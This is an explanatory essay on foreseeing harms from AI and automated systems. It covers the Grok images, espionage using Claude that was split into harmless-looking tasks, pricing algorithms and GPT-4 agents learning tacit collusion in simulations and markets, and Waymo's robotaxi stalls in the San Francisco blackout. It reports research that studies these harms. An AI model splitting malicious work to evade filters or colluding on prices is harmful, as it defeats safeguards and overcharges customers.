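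Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact course or extent. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords found for the boy. By the same reasoning, xAI could not defend itself by saying it had expected thousands of images rather than millions. A better defence would be that other people chose to make the images, because courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. They are less reluctant when a careful person would have guarded against that wrongdoing.

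### A harmful project in harmless parts

Each Grok request was easy to recognise as misuse on its own, but some misuse consists of requests that are individually innocent. Suppose a man plans to collect money for a flood charity that does not exist. On Monday he asks a chatbot for a logo, on Tuesday for a paragraph about families who have lost their homes, and on Wednesday for a thank-you letter with spaces for the donor's name and the amount. He could use a different account or a different company's chatbot each day.

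A filter that checks each request separately would not block any of them. Linking the requests is only a limited help, because a real charity needs the same three things. The fraud is in where the money goes, which the developer never sees. A filter strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop honest charities, which probably far outnumber fraudulent ones. The reply about hidden intent is therefore strong here, though it was weak in Grok's case.

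In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company said the group had disguised its purpose by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic had noticed the campaign that September, when it was already under way, and banned the accounts.

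Security researchers had expected AI-assisted espionage for years, so this kind of misuse was no more surprising than Grok's. But testing before release would have helped much less than with Grok. A tester can ask a model to undress someone in a photograph and see at once whether it complies, but a model that helps with an ordinary task is doing what it should, even if the task is part of an espionage operation. The developer has to look for patterns across many requests after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

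## Interaction: pricing programs that respond to each other

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook on developmental biology. Both sellers' pricing programs were following their rules, and nobody was misusing them. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) explains how it happened. Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a spare copy, kept checking the page until he had worked out what each program did.

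Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used programs to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and was relying on its better customer ratings. In that case, bordeebook would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it would need to charge more than profnath did.

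Together, the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. A book that starts at $40 costs about $430 after 10 rounds and $50,000 after 30. Reaching $23,698,655.93 takes ln(23,698,655.93 / 40) / ln(1.268) ≈ 56 rounds, or eight weeks at one round a day. A much smaller markup would also have made the price grow without limit, though more slowly, as long as Bordeebook's multiplier was above 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017.

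The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price.

Eisen mentions no sale at these prices, and used copies were available from $35.54, so there was probably no harm. Both prices were public, and either seller could have caught the problem weeks earlier with an alert for any new book priced at more than ten times its cheapest used copy. Presumably, few of their other listings would have set it off. But this alert works only when a price becomes absurd. If two programs settled on prices 15% too high and stayed there, neither the alert nor a person looking at the page would be likely to notice.

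### A market with a known competitive price

In economics, competitors collude when they keep prices high by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing price cuts. Cartels usually coordinate this by talking. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs could collude without talking or being told to collude.

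They built a simulated market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. In every round both sellers choose a price at the same time, and the share of customers who buy from the first is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. If each seller charges whatever is best for it given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per round:

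| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Both sellers earn more at 1.92 than at the competitive price of 1.47, but each is tempted to cut its price to 1.66, which would earn it about 7 more that round. If the other seller responds by dropping to the competitive price, each earns about 11 less in every later round. High prices can therefore last only if sellers care about future profits and expect a price cut to bring retaliation.

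### Learning by trial and error

The programs in the experiment used Q-learning, a fairly simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every situation, meaning the pair of prices from the previous round, and a column for every price it could charge. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation, with profit counting 5% less for each round of delay.

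After every round, the program corrects one cell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cell holds an estimate of 600, the program earns 30 this round, and the highest estimate in its new situation is 620. The program calculates 30 + 0.95 × 620, which is 619, and moves the cell's estimate 15% of the way from 600 to 619, to 602.85. It chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. It has no information about demand, and its instructions don't mention cooperation.

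Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N), where π is a seller's average profit once the programs have settled, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. The measure is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with up to 1,000 simulated markets for each, and the average result lay between 0.70 and 0.90. For the combination they examined most closely, it was 0.85, so each seller earned about 32 per round on the scale used in the table above.

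High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to find a better price. To rule this out, the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and watched the other. The other program cut its own price in the next round, for example by about 13% from a starting price of 1.78. The two prices then climbed back together, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it.

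After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. This pattern is consistent with punishment for the cut, whereas prices simply drifting back to their usual level would not have fallen further. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

The measure fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four, a slower decline than is usual in experiments with people.

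The most serious practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. At a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or roughly eight years if a shop changes its prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before that, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The measure recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

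### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model such as GPT-4 needs none of that practice, because it already has general knowledge of business from its training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers in nearly the same market. The copies could not communicate. Each received its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Each was told to maximise the user's long-run profit, but not that its competitor was a computer.

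After 300 rounds, prices were above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in the model's instructions. One version suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. It led to an average price of about 1.69 and a profit of 28.6, or roughly 0.55 on Calvano's measure. The other version told the model to explore different strategies but added "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". It led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

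A shopkeeper could write either sentence in good faith. It would be hard to guess that the first costs customers more, since it seems to mean little more than "make money". In another experiment, the researchers told the model that earlier profit is always better than later profit. That should make a rational seller less patient and so more willing to cut its price, but prices barely moved, and the model mentioned price wars in its notes more often than before.

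The researchers also tested whether notes about avoiding price wars helped keep prices up. They rewound the simulation to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the price again. This raised the next price by about 0.04 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes evidently affect the price, but 0.04 is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so one sentence in the notes explains only a little of the result.

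Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the main one with GPT-5.2, using only the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the profit 27.2, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. GPT-5.2's prices were lower than GPT-4's under the same instructions, but still well above the competitive level.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that wording had the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, and then tested ways to lower prices. A warning in the instructions helped somewhat. Subtracting the expected damages for collusion from the sellers' payoff brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller that set prices at random worked best. If this holds up more widely, a company that only adds "do not collude" to its instructions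 is using the least effective of these measures.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations don't show whether anything like this happens in real markets. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. The stations' prices are public, so economists could follow them almost minute by minute.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe how they and two colleagues inferred which stations had bought the software, since they could not observe this directly. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks of each other. About a fifth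 of stations met that test, most of them in the summer of 2017, which fits the date when the software arrived.

The stations that adopted the software might have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, a station that expected a good year might have been more willing to buy it. To account for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from the brand's headquarters. That support affects whether a station buys the software, but the team assumes it does not affect the station's local market conditions.

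Adopting a pricing program raised a station's margin, the gap between its selling price and its costs, by about 15%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Where all had adopted, Clark and Ershov estimate that margins were almost 40% higher than where none had. The percentage increase in price would be much smaller. For example, a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre would rise to about 11 cents.

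Better demand predictions alone do not easily explain that pattern, since a station would gain from them whatever its neighbour did. The pattern fits the simulations well, because one program cannot keep a price high by itself. Once every station in an area had adopted the software, the stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase.

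The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A version that Assad and her colleagues circulated in 2020 put the increase at 9% overall, and at 28% where there were two stations and both had adopted. The analysis also depends on identifying the adopters correctly, although random errors would more likely hide a difference than create one. The data cannot show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program or different ones, which matters a good deal for choosing a response.

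### Markets where the effect fades

A simulation with two copies of the same model favours high prices, as does a street with two petrol stations. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave the sellers different rivals, goals and information. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and measured how far above the competitive level prices ended.

| Sellers | Price rise |
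|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with less data on competitors' past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices. For example, a language model may keep its price high to signal that the other seller should do the same, but a Q-learning program cannot interpret this as a signal. A difference in model size did not lower prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. The result for three sellers suggests that adding one competitor may not be enough to keep prices down, though three sellers took longer to settle on prices than two did.

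In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) also found some reassuring evidence about older software. They paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways in a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of these pairs, 25 ended near the competitive price. The seven programs did not include Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues had found keeps prices high even when products are perfect substitutes, so the choice of learning method seems to matter a lot.

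Language models did worse for customers in this market, but only in some set-ups. Models that set a price every round, after reading the full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high against each other. Models that received a summary and updated their plan every 25 rounds gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level. When the researchers paired models with different set-ups, one model sometimes kept a high price while the other learned to stay just below it, and customers overpaid both. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking a pricing agent's model and instructions is not enough, because the same model can compete or not depending on what data it gets and how often it acts.

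People can also disrupt the effect. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The experiment found only limited evidence of higher prices, because participants often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The paper suggests treating this result as a lower bound, since real firms that believed the software was profitable would probably use it more. According to Clark and Ershov, software companies also told the market that most of their customers let the software run without intervention.

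Pricing software may also benefit shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) predicts this in categories such as office products and tools, where people look at few items before they buy. It argues that sellers' programs may also learn to bid less against each other for advertising, which lowers the sellers' costs.

Most of these experiments, however, let the programs interact only through prices. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. A short review in *Institutional AI* (2026) describes other routes, including language models that divide a market by specialising in different goods, and sellers and shopping platforms that separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants.

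No one has yet studied language models setting prices in a real market on the scale of the German petrol station study. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI, but too recently for much public data to exist. The case that today's AI agents raise real prices therefore rests on simulations, with support from the petrol stations, which used an older kind of software.

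### Why testing one program misses the effect

Suppose a company that sells pricing software tests its Q-learning program against a simulated competitor whose price stays at 1.92. The best reply to that price is about 1.66, and with enough training the program should learn to charge close to that. The tester sees it undercut its competitor by about 14% and will probably conclude that it competes fiercely. If she fixes the competitor's price at 1.47 instead, the program learns to charge about 1.47. Neither test reveals a problem, because a competitor with a fixed price never retaliates, so the program has no reason to avoid price cuts that would provoke retaliation. The two booksellers' pricing rules would also have passed a test against a fixed price. If the competitor's price had stayed at $40, bordeebook's program would have charged $50.82 every day.

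GPT-4 also passed a test of this kind. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had several models each set prices for the only seller in a market, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. That made it look like the best choice for a business. A careful merchant might also ask the model whether it would collude. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this in 2024, its reply was that it would not, and that collusion was illegal and unethical.

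A better test pairs the program with others that also adapt, lets them run until prices settle, and then forces one of them to cut its price. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities test programs in simulated markets, as do Clark and Ershov. A pair of competitive programs would pass because their prices would end near the competitive level, which the tester can calculate in a simulation. The tester should not fail a program merely because it responds to a price cut with its own, since a petrol station that isn't colluding also cuts its price when the one across the road does.

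Choosing the opponents is the hard part. A company rarely has access to its competitors' software, and the results above change with the learning method, the number of sellers and the data each seller gets. The obvious place to start is pairing a program with copies of itself, because this is easy to do and identical programs seem to be among the most likely to keep prices high.

Once the software is in use, hardly anyone is well placed to notice that it has weakened competition. The seller sees its profits rise, as it expected when it bought the software. The developer may see the same result across many customers and advertise it. Drivers see the price at the pump but not what it would have been with more competition. A large platform, a competition authority or an economist with public data has the best chance of noticing, because they may have prices for the whole market before and after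 adoption. In Germany, however, the public data also let each station's software monitor its rivals.

Clark and Ershov propose a census of which stations use which software. An authority could have started one in 2017 and recorded when each station adopted the software, instead of having to guess the dates from changes in pricing habits. Legal scholars were already warning about collusion by algorithm in 2015, but they had no clear demonstration that programs would collude without instructions until Calvano and colleagues supplied one in 2020. A company that sells learning software for setting prices today can no longer say that nobody had thought of this risk.

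### RealPage and shared software

Competitors can also end up with high prices by all taking advice from the same company, without separate programs having to learn anything. Suppose five landlords on one street send their rents and vacancies to a software firm, and its program recommends next month's rent to each of them. If the program takes all five into account, it can coordinate their rents roughly as a cartel's organiser would. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the firm as the hub.

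Tenants have made this kind of accusation about RealPage's software, which helps American landlords set rents. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 alleged that landlords used it to coordinate on higher rents. Harrington (2024) describes both sides of the dispute. RealPage says that many landlords used to set rents by simple rules of thumb, so a third party could find more profitable rents. The plaintiffs say that RealPage also made money for landlords by reducing competition between them, and that the landlords were complicit. Higher profits for landlords would fit either account, so the case depends on what the software did with their data and what they knew about it.

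The US Justice Department also brought a case, which focused on information sharing. Keppo and colleagues think their results support that approach, because giving one seller less data cut the price rise from 22% to 7%. But a ban on sharing private data would not have stopped the programs in Calvano's market, which used only past prices that any competitor could see.

The law treats the two situations very differently. Competition authorities usually look for communication between competitors. If the competitors share an adviser, the authorities can at least question that adviser and demand records. When separate programs learn to keep prices high, there is no agreement to find, and Clark and Ershov note that a company adopting such software on its own would not break the law in most countries. Daniel Glad, an American official, nonetheless told companies in May 2026 that "'The model did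 it' is not compliance" and that they need to understand their pricing technology.

The two cases also differ in how easily the firms could foresee harm. A firm that advises all five landlords has each landlord's data and its program's recommendations, so it could compare rents on that street with rents where it has only one client. Two firms that each advise one petrol station would have to pool their records to make the same comparison, and a competition authority might reasonably object to that.

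## Interaction and scale: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Pricing programs can raise prices by responding to each other. Hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco had problems for a simpler reason on 20 December 2025, when a power cut led many of them to send help requests to the same small group of people at about the same time.

The taxis belong to Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google. That Saturday, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but there was a backlog of requests, and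 some cars stood in traffic while they waited.

Waymo intended its cars to wait when they were unsure and its workers to answer requests as they came in. The harm came from the combination of these two behaviors, which is called an interaction effect, and it grew with the number of cars.

### From noon to eleven at night

The best timeline comes from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, as it was getting dark, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

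Between noon and 11 pm, the cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, which is a period of at least 120 seconds when a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stoppages, the car then drove on by itself. In at least 63, someone had to come and retrieve it.

The figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, which people have misread as a count of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 cars drove in the area during those hours, so many of them must have stopped more than once. Some stops, such as a wait at a crowded merge, had nothing to do with dark signals. But the figure doesn't measure how long the cars stood there, so a car that blocked a junction for an hour counts once, the same as a car that waited two minutes.

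The most serious known harm was to the emergency services. At least three cars got in their way, according to SFCTA, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached a Waymo executive almost at once, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but an ambulance driver can't do that. Waymo also blamed the surge in requests from cars for the slow hotline, so the city's backup for a stuck car was failing for the same reason as the cars.

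Outsiders learned these facts slowly. On 9 January Waymo declined to tell the CPUC publicly how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car on the road, or when it would have more capacity. Such secrecy is common in the industry. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an inquiry in which seven companies, including Waymo, all refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars.

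### How the backlog grows

An example with invented numbers shows how a fleet can go from coping well to gridlock within an hour. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute, and the cars normally send 8 but send 30 during a blackout. The backlog then grows by 10 requests a minute during the blackout, and each new request has to wait until the workers have dealt with all the earlier ones.

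| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 30 minutes |

If demand then fell straight back to 8 a minute, the workers could reduce the backlog by only 12 a minute and would need another 50 minutes to clear it. Stopping the surge after ten minutes would leave a backlog they could clear in about eight minutes.

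The example leaves out that a waiting car sends no new requests, so a real backlog would level off as more of the fleet got stuck. It also leaves out that stuck cars block other cars, which then need help.

Normal demand is easy to staff for because cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a burst pipe. Suppose the 8 requests a minute come from 800 cars, each with an independent 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. More than 20 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once a week, and the workers would catch up almost immediately. A blackout gives all the cars in the area the same reason to request help, so their requests bunch together.

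Growth makes this problem worse. With 8,000 cars, normal demand would be 80 requests a minute, and a capacity of about 115 would protect against chance peaks as well as 20 did before. The company would need less than six times the staff for ten times the cars, which would look efficient on ordinary days. But a blackout that affected the same share of the fleet would bring 300 requests a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would wait about 16 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for the smaller fleet.

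Waymo admitted that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was only now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It said the checks had worked in smaller outages, but that may have been little reassurance about larger ones. A blackout half as large would add 11 requests a minute instead of 22, for a total of 19, and the workers could barely keep up. Waymo could have come through many such outages without learning how close it was to the limit.

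The real numbers are mostly unknown. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) says about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company has not said how many were on duty on 20 December.

A shortage of workers may not be the whole explanation. Spread evenly over eleven hours, 7,000 crossings come to fewer than 11 a minute, and only some of those cars asked for help. If 70 workers each needed a full minute per request, they could answer 70 a minute. So the requests probably came in a much sharper burst than the average suggests, took far longer than usual to answer, or reached the workers late. The outage had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written within days of the blackout, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated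 driving, suspected that the queue of requests was poorly managed. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams. If workers answer such cars in the wrong order, they may clear one to move while another still blocks it.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and blamed two properties of such systems. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little slack for anyone to step in.

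The blackout involved a lot of complex interaction. The power cut darkened the signals, jammed the streets, disrupted phones and affected Waymo's own buildings, and each of these problems made the others harder to deal with. The confirmation check was a safety device, and Perrow warned that such devices add interactions of their own.

The coupling was looser than in a reactor. Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge, and nearly another hour passed before it suspended the service. But its cars were tightly coupled to the traffic around them, because a car that stops in a junction immediately delays everyone behind it.

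Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect trouble from a large fleet that depends on a shared help desk, but it is much less useful for working out which trouble to expect. Waymo announced changes within three days, so quite a lot could be done in this case, though an engineer who accepted the theory might conclude that nothing could.

### Applying a hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that accidents can happen when no part has failed, but she treats this as a control problem that engineers can work on. She and John Thomas developed a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps. Analysts first list the losses to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what, work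 out how each control action could be unsafe, and look for the circumstances that would make it so.

For Waymo, one loss would be the death of a patient whose ambulance arrives late. The hazard is a robotaxi stopped in a lane that the ambulance needs.

In the first control loop, a car that reaches a dark signal sends a request to a remote worker. The worker looks at the situation and sends back a confirmation, which the car can accept or reject before driving on. In a second loop above this one, managers decide how many workers are on duty and whether the service keeps running. To do this well, they need to know how long cars are waiting.

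STPA asks the same four questions about every control action, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out. Is there danger if nobody takes the action, if somebody takes it when it is unsafe, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time? The answers for the worker's confirmation might look like this:

| Problem with the confirmation | What could happen at a dark signal |
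|---|---|
| It never comes | The phone network fails and the car stays in the junction |
| It is wrong | The worker tells the car to go as a fire engine comes through |
| It arrives too late | The car blocks the junction for half an hour |
| It applies for too long | The car still relies on it after a pedestrian has stepped out |

A remote worker's wrong answer can be dangerous. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a worker.

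In San Francisco, confirmation arrived too late. The analyst now has to ask how that could happen, and one plausible answer is that many cars request confirmation at once. That leads to testable requirements. For example, managers must get an alert when the average wait passes one minute, and a car that has had no answer after 30 seconds must clear the junction by itself. Smith had been arguing for four years for a minimum standard on where an automated car may stop.

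The same questions apply to the managers' loop, where suspending the service is a control action that can also come too late. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. But suspending too early strands people who need a ride home in a blackout. Waymo told the city hearing that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

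Anyone who draws this loop today already knows where to look, so the exercise is open to hindsight bias. The method can capture the hazard, since one of its standard questions is whether an action comes too late. But an analyst in 2024 might not have thought of a blackout, or might not have ranked a slow answer above the dozens of other entries that a full analysis produces.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

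Engineers have long used STPA for aircraft, trains and cars, including self-driving ones, but few people have tried it on other AI systems. Rismani and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts blood infections in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main steps still applied but needed adapting, because people often can't see how an AI system reaches its output and disagree about what counts as harm. They judged that the method revealed hazards that build up from several small problems and helped trace each harm to someone who could reduce it.

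This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the researchers who carried out the analyses also judged what the method had given them. A stronger test would have one team use STPA and another use an ordinary workshop on the same system before release, then compare the problems each team listed with what later went wrong.

The best evidence of STPA's practical value comes from ordinary software. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google apparently judged that fixing them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Hindsight may have inflated that estimate, but avoiding even one such incident could justify that much work.

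A small developer may find it harder to spare the time. The insulin case took monthly meetings over eight months, and the storyboard case took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Mylius hopes that language models can do more of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that an AI tool used for safety analysis needs analysing too. Its STPA of one such tool found hazards including the software emailing a report with unresolved errors.

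An analysis can also go out of date. If it was done when Waymo had a hundred cars, it might have correctly found that late answers were unlikely, but that finding could become wrong as the fleet grew, even if the software stayed the same.

### Was a citywide blackout an obvious scenario?

Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), and the case for this is strong. California has blackouts, wildfires and earthquakes. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic signals, so it had foreseen them. Before the state approved the commercial service in August 2023, city officials had also flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic, according to Fortune.

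Koopman spoke after the blackout, so his remark carries less weight than the several warnings given before it. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, a paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley urged regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Smith adds that he and Wansley had called for planning that covered "overwhelmed remote assistants", which is very close to what happened.

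Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, had already modelled how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests arrive in large batches, and had worked out the probability that demand would exceed capacity.

Waymo told the CPUC in its defence that the combination of circumstances was a "novel challenge", and this claim has some merit. A single car at a dark signal would have passed a test, and the cars had done well in smaller outages and in the first hours of this one. All this was good evidence that the cars could handle a blackout. The useful question was whether the people supporting the cars could handle requests from all of them at once, and a general warning about emergencies doesn't necessarily lead anyone to ask it.

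Even so, Waymo could have checked whether its workers could handle the requests for help in a large blackout, without having to predict a substation fire. It knew how many cars it had in each part of the city, how often they had requested help in smaller outages, and how many workers were on duty. It could have used these figures to estimate the workload if a third of San Francisco lost power on a busy evening, and repeated the estimate as the fleet grew, since a small fleet would have passed. The estimate might still have missed the problem if slow replies mattered as much as the number of requests. A drill in which several hundred simulated cars sent requests to real workers would have been a better check, because it would also have measured how long replies took.

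City officials saw the blocked streets but not the queue, so they could not have run this check. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. That would at least force someone to reassess a fleet as it grows.

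### How the fixes fared in 2026

Waymo made two changes to reduce the queue. Managers now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they should act sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. In the worked example, cutting blackout demand from 30 requests a minute to below 20 would remove the backlog without extra staff. But the cars would then make more crossings without a human check, which Waymo had added because it was unsure about such crossings.

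At the March hearing, a Waymo manager conceded that "we did not perform well" in answering emergency crews and said that the company now kept a line open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The regulations described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), announced in April, require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

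San Francisco does not seem to have had another blackout of that size, so the changes for dark signals remain largely untested. But large numbers of the cars have since got stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display jammed the roads of the Presidio, a large park, and many people lost phone service. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded and that some needed towing. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote workers can't free a hundred cars at once. An alert that counts requests about dark signals would not have helped, because the signals were not the problem.

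Meanwhile, regulators let Waymo expand. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the December blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that staff asked the company in May how it would protect people during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August. Staff ruled that the transit agency's objection was outside the scope of their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for the safety of driverless cars on the road.

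In November, storms flooded parts of the city. On the 18th, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and the company paused service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) adds that Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had already scaled back service. Five days later, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 am, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

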